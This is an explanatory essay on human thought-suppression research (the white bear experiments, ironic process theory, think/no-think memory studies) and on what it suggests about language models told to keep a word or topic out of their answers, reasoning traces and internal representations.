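# What research on suppressing human thoughts suggests about directing machine reasoning

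## What is being compared when a person and a model are both told to avoid a thought?

Thought suppression is the deliberate attempt to keep a particular thought out of mind. People are not very good at it, and trying not to think of something can make them think of it more. Users and developers now give similar instructions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, telling them to avoid a subject or to keep a certain word or style out of their reasoning. Several research groups have asked whether the human findings also apply to these models.

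Three areas of psychology research are relevant here. Research on thought suppression examines when people can keep a thought out and when it returns. The review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* points out that the field's two main laboratory methods lead to contradictory conclusions. Research on inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, examines its role in thinking. Research on verbal overshadowing covers cases where describing something in words, such as a face, makes people worse at a later task, such as recognising it.

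In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students to try not to think of a white bear. A user today might tell a model "do not mention the Eiffel Tower while you reason". In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues tested models on prompts very close to that: "Write about a trip to Paris. Do not mention the Eiffel." In each case the instruction names the target, meaning the thought, word or topic to avoid. Naming the target causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the experiments on models, because of how a model writes.

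### How a model produces text

A language model estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text around it. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) explains that in practice this is often only the preceding text, called the context.

A language model writes one token at a time. It turns each token in the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in the small models whose internals researchers most often study). In each layer, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier position and mix information from the highly weighted ones into the current position. If the text so far ends with "from the hotel we walked to the", the numbers at that last word can already include information from "Paris" at the top of the prompt and from an instruction several paragraphs back. After the final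 layer, the model converts those numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

The probability of a longer phrase is a product of such steps, a rule that Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write out in logarithms. If "Eiffel" and "Tower" are one token each, then:

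p(Eiffel Tower | context) = p(Eiffel | context) × p(Tower | context, Eiffel)

A prohibition adds a few tokens to the context. When it works, those tokens lower the probability of the target word. This loop has no separate mechanism for turning a word off.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between special markers that set off the model's reasoning, and the main response as everything afterwards. The model generates both through the same token-by-token process. When the answer begins, the whole trace is in the context, and the model can attend to it just as it attends to the user's prompt.

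### Three things that "avoiding a topic" can mean

A model told not to think about the Eiffel Tower might keep it out of its answer, its reasoning trace, or its internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers that carry information about a concept. Success in one does not guarantee success in another.

Kwon and colleagues gave six openly available reasoning models the same questions and instructions, varying only whether the instructions applied to the trace or the answer. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% in the trace. The instructions concerned language, length and format (write in capitals, use no commas), so the figures do not measure how well a model keeps a topic out of its trace. But they suggest that a model's compliance in its answers is a poor guide to its compliance in its trace. A year later, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026)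 begins with the same contrast, citing earlier work in which models readily followed instructions outside the trace but largely failed to follow them inside it. That work also found that control over the trace improves with model size, so the gap may not be permanent.

A model's answer can omit a concept that its internal representations still contain. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The word "knife" never appears, but the description may still drift towards chopping and cutting boards. Ramnauth and Scassellati used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from a model's internal representations. After they discarded outputs that contained the forbidden word, the probe still detected the concept far more readily than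 when the prompt had never raised it. They acknowledge that a probe can recover information that plays no part in what the model goes on to write.

A model's answers, reasoning traces and internal representations also differ in who can observe them. Anyone can read an answer, but traces are not always available. Kwon and colleagues had to leave out the closed commercial models because, as of October 2025, the companies did not supply the traces their analysis needed. Only a model's developer can examine its internal representations, unless the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

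### The nearest human counterparts

The model's answer corresponds closely to a person's speech. Both are public, and both can comply with a rule about words regardless of the internal processes that produce them.

The closest human counterpart to a model's reasoning trace is a person's report of their thoughts. Wegner and colleagues had students talk aloud to a tape recorder and ring a bell whenever the bear came to mind, so that spoken mentions and unspoken thoughts could be counted separately. But people can ring a bell only for thoughts they notice. In *Unnoticed intrusions* (2013), Baird, Smallwood and colleagues asked people to suppress thoughts of a former partner and press a key whenever they noticed one. They also interrupted some participants at irregular intervals to ask what they were thinking. In 18% of the interruptions during reading and 22% of those during quiet sitting, the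 person was thinking of the former partner but hadn't reported it.

A trace has no gap of quite that kind, since every token in it is recorded. It is still a loose counterpart, because its words stay in the context and feed into every later token, whereas a bell ring signals a thought to the experimenter and is then over. Once the target appears in the trace, attention can pick it up again. The bell also complicates the comparison because it gave the students two jobs, to avoid the bear and to watch for it, while most prompts to models include only the first. Mamat et al. argue that the wording of the students' instructions is less straightforward than it seems, and that this limits how far the conclusions generalise.

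The human counterpart of a model's internal representations could be either a thought that a person has but does not report, like those Baird and colleagues caught, or brain activity. UNSW's *Can't get you outta my head* (2020) describes a study in which psychologists scanned 15 people who had read a prompt naming either a red apple or green broccoli and were trying for 12 seconds not to picture it. Eight were confident that they had succeeded, but a decoding algorithm could still tell from patterns in their visual cortex which object they were avoiding. The method resembles a probe, as does the one in *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation*, where researchers trained a classifier to detect signs that an unwanted scene had come back to mind.

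A probe measures how well "knife" can be recovered from a model's internal numbers, but researchers cannot tell from the score whether it corresponds to an unreported thought, mere neural activity, or neither. Models can also be measured more directly than brains. A brain scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neurons firing, while researchers with access to a model can read its internal numbers exactly and change them to see what happens.

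### Four conditions, and why the second one matters

Whichever level an experimenter measures, a fair test of a prohibition needs four versions of the prompt. With "Write about a trip to Paris" as the common opening, they could look like this:

| Condition | What follows the opening | What a comparison with the forbidden condition captures |
|---|---|---|
| Target absent | Nothing | The effect of naming the target and of forbidding it, mixed together |
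| Target mentioned | "My sister owns a poster of the Eiffel Tower." | The effect of forbidding it, with naming held roughly constant |
| Target requested | "Mention the Eiffel Tower." | Whether an order to avoid differs from an order to include |
| Target forbidden | "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower." | |

The mention control is a comparison prompt that names the target without forbidding it. Experimenters often leave it out, but without it the most striking result, that the target is more probable after a ban than with no instruction, means very little.

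The reason is an effect that Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call contextual entrainment. Any token that has already appeared in the context becomes more probable as the next token, even if it is irrelevant. When they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, the model's probability for "Promotion" as the answer rose. Such words typically start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and a distracting context can multiply that by 10 to 100. Every model they tested showed the effect.

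"Do not mention the Eiffel Tower" contains the words "Eiffel Tower". So a ban should raise the target's probability somewhat even in a model that ignores the "do not" completely. The two influences multiply:

p(forbidden) / p(absent) = [p(mentioned) / p(absent)] × [p(forbidden) / p(mentioned)]

Suppose the target word has a probability of 0.001 when it is absent from the prompt, 0.02 when it is merely mentioned and 0.005 when it is forbidden. An experimenter who measured only the first and last of these would conclude that the ban made the word five times as likely. But mentioning the word made it twenty times as likely, and the ban then cut that probability by three quarters. To claim that prohibition itself backfires, one has to show that the word is more likely when forbidden than when merely mentioned.

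Several of the experiments on models cannot settle this because they lack a mention control, a prompt that names the target without banning it. Mann and colleagues compared their bans with a neutral prompt that left out both the ban and the target's name. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the probability of an expected answer (Paris, as the capital of France) with and without the line "Do not use the word". The instruction raised the target's probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and in 13% of those where it held. Entrainment may well explain these increases, but the effect of the prohibition itself cannot be measured without a mention control.

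Ramnauth and Scassellati come closer, with five conditions, but none is a bare mention. The one they label "direct mention" is a request ("Include white bear in the description"). They also forbade some targets by description, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", to show that repeating the name could not fully explain their results. The description avoids the name but still supplies the idea. In the first layer, the probe's mean score across token positions was 0.160 when the target was absent, 0.792 when it was forbidden and 0.761 when it was requested. Opposite instructions gave almost the same score, as one would expect if the probe at that depth were mostly detecting the name.

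Comparing an instruction to think about something with an instruction not to think about it has the advantage that both name the thing. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports such a comparison for a model that handles images as well as text. While writing a fixed sentence about a picture, the model was told either to imagine an unrelated thing or not to think about that thing. Across a broad band of later layers, the internal trace of the thing was stronger under the "imagine" instruction for 95% to 99% of the concepts tested. The instruction therefore has an effect beyond that of naming the thing. These two conditions alone can't show whether the request strengthened the representation or the prohibition weakened it, because that depends on how strong it would have been if the thing were only mentioned.

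*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) includes prompts that mention a word without giving an order about it, such as "I often think about" the word and "I don't often think about" it. These positive and negative versions differed much less than "think about" and "don't think about" did, or not at all. So a negation near the word does not by itself explain the effect of a direct order. The controls test only that point, not the broader question of whether a forbidden concept ends up above or below one that the prompt merely mentions.

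A careful experimenter would also use several control mentions, because their wording makes a difference. Niu and colleagues found that false statements raise the probability of their words more than true statements do. Liu and Chu, who extended the work to whole sentences in 26 models, found that entrainment shrinks as models grow, so each model needs its own control. An experimenter cannot use the size of the naming effect in a small model to correct a result from a large one.

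Psychologists had met the same difficulty earlier. In *Dream Rebound*, Wegner, Wenzlaff and Kozak had people write down their thoughts for five minutes before sleep. Some were told to suppress thoughts of a particular person, some were told to think of that person, and others mentioned the person and then wrote about whatever they liked. All three exercises tended to make people dream of the person more, and suppression had the largest effect. A model would have to show the same ordering before anyone could attribute the target's return to the prohibition rather than to the name it contains.

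## When does trying not to think of something bring it back?

A suppressed thought may come to mind more often while a person is still trying to keep it out (immediate enhancement) or after they stop trying (ironic rebound). The white bear experiment made rebound famous, but later research has cast doubt on how large the effect is, and even on whether it exists. Later research has also found some evidence of immediate enhancement, but only in people doing another demanding task at the same time.

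### The white bear and the red Volkswagen

The white bear comes from Dostoyevsky, who posed the problem of trying not to think of one in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* in 1863, according to *Thought Suppression*, a web page by Daniel Wegner. Wegner and colleagues ran their first experiment with 34 students at Trinity University in San Antonio. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and spent five minutes practising saying aloud whatever came to mind. The experimenter then told 17 of them to carry on but try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or the bear came to mind. After five minutes, they spent another five trying to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell each time. The other 17 did the same two tasks in the opposite order.

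The researchers counted rings that came with a spoken mention, rings alone and mentions alone. Added together, the average number of reports per student was:

| Group | Five minutes of suppressing | Five minutes of thinking of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Thought of the bear first | 7.27 | 16.38 |

Students who began by suppressing still thought of the bear more than once a minute. Most people remember this result from the experiment, but it isn't immediate enhancement, at least compared with students told to think of the bear. Those students reported it an average of 16.38 times in the same opening five minutes, and the suppressors reported it less than half as often.

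The right-hand column shows the rebound. Students who had already suppressed the bear reported it 22.06 times when they were allowed to think of it, about a third more than students who had not. With only 17 students in each group, the difference was barely significant at the 5% level. Thinking about the bear first made no reliable difference to how well students later suppressed it.

Students usually rang the bell less often as a five-minute period went on, but those thinking of the bear after suppressing it rang more often. In the recordings, many students said early on that they would think of something else. They could mostly keep the bear away while talking about that other thing, but it tended to come back when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

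Wegner and colleagues attributed the rebound to what they called negative cueing. A student who is avoiding the bear might turn to the light switch, find it dull, and look for something else. The student then wonders what the task was, remembers the bear, and has to start again. The light switch and many other things in the room become faintly associated with the bear because the student used them as distractions. When the student is later free to think of the bear, these things bring it to mind.

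If this is right, a person who always uses the same distraction should create fewer reminders. A second experiment tested this with usable recordings from 49 students. Two groups repeated the original procedure. A third group also began by suppressing, but the experimenter asked them to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind.

During suppression, students given the Volkswagen as a distraction thought of the bear about as often as the others. But when everyone was asked to think of the bear, students who had already suppressed it without a set distraction reported it about 34 times, compared with 21 times in the Volkswagen group and 15 in the group that had not yet suppressed it. They also talked about it for longer, 116 seconds compared with about 65 in each of the other groups, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

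The result supports the idea that a single distraction reduces rebound, but leaves some doubt about why. If using the Volkswagen prevented reminders from forming, students who mentioned it more often should have had fewer bear thoughts later. The correlation was in the opposite direction and was not significant. The students without a distraction had also reported the bear more often during suppression than the group that suppressed second, which had not happened in the first experiment, so they may have been more willing to report it. But the two groups did not differ in this way in how long they talked about the bear during suppression, which is some evidence against that explanation.

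### Ironic process theory

Negative cueing explains why a thought might return later, after many distractions have become linked to it, but it is less useful for explaining why suppression can fail almost immediately. Wegner proposed a broader theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), in which an attempt to control the mind starts two searches. An operating process searches for thoughts that fit the goal, while a monitoring process searches for thoughts that don't, to check whether the operating process needs to do more.

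When a smoker tries not to think about cigarettes, the operating process looks for anything else to think about, such as dinner or next week's holiday. This process is conscious and takes effort. The monitoring process runs outside awareness, takes very little effort, and checks for thoughts of cigarettes. When it finds one, the smoker goes back to looking for a distraction. But searching for a thought keeps it slightly more available than it would otherwise be. This normally does little harm, because dinner and the holiday occupy the smoker's attention.

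Now suppose the smoker also has to remember a nine-digit number. Rehearsing the digits uses up the effort that was going into finding other things to think about, but the monitoring process needs so little effort that it continues almost unchanged. The smoker is still alert to cigarettes but has fewer other thoughts to replace them. *When the Antidote is the Poison*, a later statement of the theory, lists stress, distraction and time pressure among the conditions that can have this effect.

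If this account is right, people with nothing else to do should usually manage to suppress a thought. Under cognitive load, they should do so badly that the thought comes to mind more easily than it does for people trying to concentrate on it. The thought should also rebound once they stop suppressing it, with or without load.

Researchers explain the predicted rebound in different ways. In one explanation, the person stops looking for distractions but remains sensitive to the target, so the monitoring process causes the rebound as well as the effect during suppression. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, instead attribute rebound to negative cueing, an older idea, and use the monitoring process to explain only what happens during suppression. If they are right, evidence for either effect doesn't support the other.

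The theory also applies to people who are trying to concentrate. They have to check for lapses, so load should make irrelevant thoughts more available to them. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes experiments in which people named the colours of printed words. They were slow to name the colour of a word they were trying not to think about, apparently because its meaning caught their attention. People who were concentrating on certain words while under load were slow to name the colours of other words. On this account, checking for failure causes the problem, and people can do that even without a prohibition.

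Some of the direct evidence on load is striking. Wegner describes a word association task in which people under time pressure blurted out a word they were suppressing more often than people who were concentrating on it. In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do, but when they were rehearsing a nine-digit number, they reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction.

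Something similar can happen with movements. People who held a weight on a string and tried to stop it swinging in a particular direction often made it swing that way, and did so even more often while counting backwards from 1,000 in threes. But Wegner wrote that these ironic effects are often small, that experimenters often need artificial mental loads or time limits to produce them, and that successful control is probably far more common.

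### What the pooled studies show

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined the results of controlled studies in a meta-analysis. They found that target thoughts became less frequent during suppression, with a small to moderate rebound afterwards. The size of the rebound depended on what people were suppressing and how the experimenters measured their thoughts. It was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although few of the studies included such people.

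Wang and colleagues thought that this analysis and another from 2012 had not tested immediate enhancement fairly, because neither had separate results for people under load. They collected 83 effects from 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. They expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A positive *d* means that suppressors thought of the target more often, or that it came to mind more readily for them.

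| When researchers measured the target | Load during suppression | Effects (people) | Average *d* (95% interval) | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | 35 (1,537) | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression | Yes | 7 (355) | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| Afterwards | No | 38 (1,555) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) | −0.08 |
| Afterwards | Yes | 3 (81) | 0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) | 1.92 |

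The last column is meant to correct for journals being more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. The method is to check whether less precise studies report larger effects, and to use that trend to estimate what a very precise study would find. It can give odd results when there is little data. The figure of 1.92 comes from three effects and 81 people, which is too little data to draw any conclusion from.

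The best-supported result is that people without a second task think of the target less often while suppressing it than people who are trying to think of it. The effect is large and remains after the correction, although its size varied greatly between studies. The pattern reverses under load, as Wegner predicted. This reversal also remains after the correction, but it is based on much less data.

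Rebound is the weakest of these findings. Combining the studies with and without load gave an average of 0.19, which was just significant, and the correction reduced it to −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that rebound doesn't exist, because the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. They called for large replications in several laboratories, with the methods and analysis registered in advance.

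All of these numbers depend on the comparison group. Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppression with concentrating on the target. They left out comparisons with people who could think about anything they liked, because they reasoned that someone without a goal cannot fail in the way the theory describes. That makes sense as a test of the theory, but it limits what the averages show about suppression in general. The −1.38 shows that people who are avoiding thoughts of a bear think of it less than people who are trying to think of it, but they might still think of it more than people who were never told about the bear.

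The result under load has a similar problem, because load also makes it harder to concentrate. Suppose suppressors normally have 5 target thoughts and concentrators have 15, and load changes those numbers to 7 and 6. The suppressors now have more, but mostly because the concentrators lost focus. The earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite did find changes in both groups. Even so, a positive effect in this comparison doesn't establish that a distracted person would have been better off not trying to suppress the thought.

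The results may also depend on how thoughts were measured. The studies that found immediate enhancement under load mostly used indirect measures, such as the colour-naming task, rather than self-reports. The only study in the group that did not find it used self-reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may under-report forbidden thoughts to show that they are following instructions, which would hide the effect. The indirect measures may instead be detecting something other than conscious thoughts of the target. Most of these studies put everyone under load, so comparing load with no load largely means comparing different experiments, which differed in other ways too.

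### How often rebound fails to appear

Individual results on rebound are less consistent than the averages suggest. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Aneta Niczyporuk points out that the effect was numerically reversed in 18% of cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% in the 2020 one. Some small studies would show a reversal even if the effect were real but small. Still, 46% is close to the 50% expected if suppression made no difference afterwards. Niczyporuk concludes that rebound replicates poorly and that selective publication has probably exaggerated it.

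In *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals* (2001), Purdon and Clark had already described the findings on thought frequency as inconsistent. They pointed out that few studies had tested obsessional thoughts, even though theories of obsessive-compulsive disorder had already adopted Wegner's idea. They assigned 219 people to suppress or not suppress a neutral, positive or obsessional thought.

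Indirect measures give more consistent support for paradoxical effects, but it isn't clear what they measure. Some experimenters have measured how quickly people recognise words related to the target, assuming that faster responses mean the target is more active in the mind. According to Niczyporuk, these experiments typically confirm paradoxical effects, but many don't check whether the response times match people's own reports. When researchers do check, the two don't always match.

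Results are also mixed when people try to suppress things other than thoughts. In *No sound is more distracting*, Kolbeinsson, Asutay and colleagues (2022) had people memorise sequences of letters while the same noise played in their headphones. Half were told to shut the noise out with all their power, and the rest were given no instruction about it. In the first experiment, which used a neutral noise and 60 people, those told to shut it out later responded faster on two other tasks that included the sound, but they didn't rate it as louder or more unpleasant than the control group did.

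The second experiment used an unpleasant sound resembling tinnitus. This time the suppressors rated the sound as louder, and they made more errors in a visual search task while it was playing. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had predicted that suppression would make people both more alert to the sound and more distracted by it. But the search task showed faster responses in the first experiment and more errors in the second, so they call the support for a rebound preliminary.

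It is also unclear how long a rebound lasts. Most experiments measure it for as long as the preceding suppression period, and Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't show what happens after the first ten minutes. Wegner cites studies in which suppressed thoughts kept returning for days, though he describes those as extreme cases.

### Other explanations for a later return

If rebound does occur, priming is another possible cause, besides the monitoring process and negative cueing. Each time the bear comes to mind, or the person remembers what to avoid, the idea may become a little easier to retrieve. Of the human explanations, priming is the closest to contextual entrainment in language models, because both depend only on exposure.

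Priming could account for the first white bear result. The students who suppressed first had already thought of the bear about six times before they were asked to think of it deliberately, while the comparison group began with the deliberate task. Wang and colleagues repeat a 1991 objection by Clark, Ball and Pape that the two groups did this task at different points in the session, so fatigue or another order effect could be mixed up with the effect of suppression.

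Other experiments avoid this by having the control group think about the target during the first period, then asking both groups to think about it in the second. The controls have now had more exposure than the suppressors, so priming alone would make the controls report more thoughts of the target, the opposite of a rebound. But the controls are also thinking about the target for a second period. Wegner's students reported the bear less often as a period of thinking about it went on, unless they had just been suppressing it. If the controls are bored by the second period, the suppressors may appear to rebound when they are only less bored.

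The red Volkswagen result is harder to explain by exposure. The students given the Volkswagen as a distraction also thought of the bear repeatedly during suppression, yet they showed no clear rebound afterwards. Negative cueing explains this better. If the reminders are in the room, moving to a different room should also weaken the rebound. Testing this would help to separate negative cueing from the monitoring explanation, which predicts that the rebound should persist in the new room because the monitoring process is mental.

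Förster and Liberman have proposed that someone who keeps thinking of the bear despite trying not to may infer that they must want to think of it, and that this belief leads them to think of it more when they are allowed to. Niczyporuk thinks this explains some findings that are hard to reconcile with Wegner's theory. Another suggestion is that the unfinished goal of suppressing the thought keeps it active. Neither explains why people fail at the start, before they have any failures to interpret.

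### Other explanations for failure during suppression

Telling someone not to do something can make them want to do it. Psychologists call this reactance, and it could explain why a forbidden thought comes to mind. Wegner and colleagues rejected it as a full explanation in 1987. They argued that an order to think of a bear also restricts a person's freedom, so students who received that order first should have avoided the bear especially well when they were later told to suppress the thought. Instead, those students reported the bear an average of 7.27 times while suppressing, compared with 6.30 for the group that suppressed first.

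That argument assumes that orders and prohibitions provoke similar amounts of resistance. *Taming the white bear* (Wallaert, Ward and Mann, 2023) reports evidence that they don't. In a pilot study, 181 students received candy and were told to eat it, told not to eat it, or given no instruction. Those told not to eat the candy rated their freedom to eat it as more restricted than the control group did (6.81 against 5.80 on a nine-point scale). Those told to eat it felt no more restricted than the control group in their freedom to eat other things.

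Wallaert and colleagues then tried to reduce reactance by changing the wording of the instruction. They told some people to try not to think of a white bear, and told others the same but added "but of course if you need to, feel free". In a study of 171 students, those given the softer instruction said the bear had taken up somewhat less of their attention, 4.80 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale. In the main experiment, 108 students listed their thoughts for five minutes. Under high cognitive load, the softer instruction helped them suppress the thought more successfully.

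This is good evidence that the wording of an instruction matters, but it doesn't show that reactance, rather than the monitoring process, causes the failures. People who have permission to fail may check for failure less often, which would also help according to Wegner's theory. Wegner suggested that people might avoid unwanted thoughts better by relaxing their efforts to control them. The experiments also tested only failures during suppression, so they don't settle whether reactance causes a later rebound. Knowing the cause would help in comparing people with language models, because reactance depends on caring about a lost freedom. A similar failure in a model would need a different explanation unless there were evidence that the model has a similar motive.

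Cognitive load may also interrupt suppression as well as use up attention. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024) argue in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* that many load experiments make people switch between tasks. In the word association experiments, a person has to suppress a target, listen to another word, and then respond to it. To listen, the person has to set the suppression task aside, and returning to it takes time and leads to mistakes. Switching also interrupts the repeated effort that some methods of suppression may require. If so, the target might come back because the person has briefly stopped suppressing it, and a monitoring process would not be needed to explain its return.

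Giving people a load that doesn't require switching would test this. Mamat and colleagues suggest that suppression might then hold up, but they don't report an experiment that tests it. Existing studies have used loads as different as memorising numbers, tolerating pain and responding to words under time pressure. These probably involve different amounts of switching, but Wang and colleagues had only seven effects, too few to compare them.

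The instructions may cause some of the failures. "Try not to think" could mean blocking out all thoughts, choosing a replacement, humming a tune or letting the mind wander, and Mamat and colleagues note that the original experimenters didn't check which of these people were doing. Mamat and colleagues also suggest that asking people to ring a bell "every time" they think of the bear leads them to expect that they will. Niczyporuk asks what should count as a thought about a white bear, and whether that includes a passing memory of the instruction or a thought about the animal's teeth.

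In an early follow-up, Shackelford, Wegner and Schneider repeated the procedure with three groups of ten, one with the usual instructions, one without the bell, and one with the bell but without thinking aloud. In the original experiment, students who reported the bear often in one period tended to report it often in the other if they had started by thinking of it, but not if they had started by suppressing it. All three new groups suppressed first, and they showed no such relationship either. That suggests the bell wasn't producing this part of the pattern, but the groups reported their thoughts too differently for their averages to be compared. In another follow-up, people who hadn't practised thinking aloud reported the bear less often during suppression. Wegner and colleagues thought that people might need to be comfortable with the procedure before they would admit to having trouble.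 Differences in how willing people are to report a thought could therefore explain some of the variation between experiments.

A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter has to name the bear. Anderson and Huddleston argue that this makes the task hard from the start, because people must remember what to avoid. Niczyporuk agrees that naming the target makes it more active in the mind, but points out that people can often suppress named targets in the short run. In everyday life, too, people usually know which thought they want to get rid of. In think/no-think studies, people practise blocking a memory when they see a reminder of it. These studies don't name the target during suppression, and people tend to remember it less well afterwards.

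## When do people keep a thought out, and what is left of it?

In think/no-think studies, people remember the items they avoided slightly less well than items they weren't asked to avoid. This counts against the idea that suppression always strengthens a thought, because people would then remember the avoided items better.

### The think/no-think task

Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced the task in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (2001). In their first experiment, 32 students learned 40 pairs of loosely related words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until they could recall the second word of at least half the pairs when shown the first. In the next phase, the students saw only the first word of a pair, the cue, on a screen. For some cues they had to say the second word aloud, and for others they had to keep it from coming to mind at all. Each of these cues appeared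 1, 8 or 16 times. The remaining pairs, called the baseline, did not appear in this phase.

Suppose a student has learned that "ordeal" is one of the cues to block. A cross appears for a fifth of a second, followed by "ordeal". Nothing on the screen marks it as a cue to block, so the student has to recognise it. The student must keep looking at "ordeal" for four seconds without thinking of "roach", and saying "roach" sets off a loud beep. After a short pause, another cue appears, and it probably calls for an answer, as two thirds of the trials do. This keeps students in the habit of answering, so they have to override that habit when "ordeal" returns. After 16 trials with "ordeal", the student has spent about a minute avoiding "roach".

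Anderson and Green then told the students to drop the earlier rule and give the second word for every cue. The more often students had avoided a word, the less often they recalled it, and after 16 attempts they recalled fewer of the avoided words than of the baseline words. In *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, a later study with the same task, people recalled 92% of the words they had practised recalling, 83% of the baseline words and 75% of the words they had avoided.

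Unlike the white bear studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, this experiment compares suppression with leaving the target alone.

There are several possible reasons why a student might forget "roach". The student may have got used to thinking of something else on seeing "ordeal", and this other thought now gets in the way. The link between the two words may have weakened. Or the memory of "roach" may itself have become harder to reach, which Anderson and Green call inhibition. To separate these, they also tested each word with a new cue, made up of a category and a first letter:

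| Possible cause of forgetting | Recall when the cue is "ordeal" | Recall when the cue is "insect r__" |
|---|---|---|
| Another thought now competes with "roach" | Worse | Unchanged |
| The link from "ordeal" to "roach" is weaker | Worse | Unchanged |
| The memory of "roach" is harder to reach | Worse | Worse |

Recall was worse by similar amounts with both cues, so Anderson and Green concluded that people had inhibited the memory itself. But the new cue may not rule out interference from the competing thought, because a student who sees "insect r" might think back through the original cues. Niczyporuk also notes that the effect is less robust with new cues than with the original ones.

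Anderson and Green ran three more experiments to rule out simpler explanations. In one, they paid students for correct answers and encouraged them to guess, in case the students remembered the words but were holding them back, and the students still forgot. In another, they addressed the possibility that students had guessed the researchers expected forgetting. They told the students the opposite, that trying not to think of something makes people think of it more and should therefore improve their memory. Most of the students believed this but still forgot the avoided words.

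In the last experiment, 16 students had to recall the second word without saying it. This time, memory did not get worse with repetition. The forgetting therefore seems to come from keeping the word out of mind rather than from not saying it.

Brain imaging offers some support for inhibition. According to Niczyporuk's review, when people block a memory, parts of the right prefrontal cortex become involved and activity falls in the hippocampus, which helps retrieve memories. Activity in both regions predicts how well people do on the final test. Blocking may briefly weaken memory in general, because people also remember unrelated material less well when experimenters show it close in time to a blocking trial.

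### How much people forget

Suppression-induced forgetting is psychologists' term for worse memory of avoided items than of baseline items. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues pooled 96 effects from 25 studies in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020). The average effect in healthy people was 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.43), though the researchers warned that selective publication might have inflated it.

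Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, analysed far more data, 500 effects from 120 studies, and estimated the average effect at roughly 0.20 to 0.40. On recall tests, people remembered 5 to 6 percentage points fewer of the avoided items than of the baseline items, whether the cue was old or new. On recognition tests, the difference was 2 to 4 points. Anderson, who helped invent the task, co-wrote the paper, but its average is close to the earlier one.

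These differences are small. Anderson and Green had five pairs in each condition, so a gap of 6 points would mean about one extra forgotten word for every three people. A single experiment can easily miss an effect of that size, or find a much larger one by chance.

The effect also varies a lot between studies. Clark and colleagues found more forgetting when people had practised blocking an item more often, though they report this only for tests with the original cue. People also forgot more when suppressing personal memories or worries about the future than when suppressing words or pictures. Stramaccia and colleagues found that healthy people forgot considerably more when instructions told them how to avoid the memory than when instructions were vague. This may also matter for the white bear experiments, which gave vague instructions.

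Some experiments have found no forgetting. Niczyporuk lists at least seven publications in which healthy people failed to show the effect, and suggests that long sessions, tired or uncooperative participants, and the choice of materials may have contributed. These failures make up a smaller share of the research than the failures to find ironic rebound. Wolsink and colleagues (2026) found no significant forgetting for neutral or negative words when they analysed the two separately, and suppression did not slow recall either. They say their results support growing doubts about the effect. A registered replication in several laboratories, already under way in 2025, should give a better estimate than another small study would.

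People with anxiety or depression may be less able to suppress memories in this way. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.05 for people with more depression and −0.21 for people with more anxiety. A negative effect means people remembered the avoided items better than the baseline items. The people most likely to want to suppress a thought may therefore have the most trouble doing it, at least without practice.

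### Blocking a thought or replacing it

People can avoid thinking of "roach" in two main ways. In direct suppression, they look at "ordeal" and stop anything from coming to mind. In thought substitution, they think of something else, such as a courtroom, each time "ordeal" appears.

Clark and colleagues found that substitution produced more forgetting than other instructions when the memory test used the original cue, and less when it used a new one. This makes sense if substitution works mainly through competition. After enough practice, "ordeal" brings the courtroom to mind before "roach". But "insect r__" has no link to the courtroom, so the new thought doesn't keep "roach" from coming to mind. If direct suppression makes the memory itself harder to reach, it should cause forgetting with either cue.

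The difference could matter outside the laboratory. Someone who wants to stop thinking of a former partner whenever a certain song plays could practise thinking of a holiday instead. That might work well when the song plays but help little when they find an old photograph. The experiments used words and pictures much more often than songs and former partners, so this is only a guess.

The red Volkswagen was also a replacement thought, but people had no fixed reminder to link it to. In the think/no-think task, the same cue appears each time, so a chosen replacement may help in the two experiments for different reasons.

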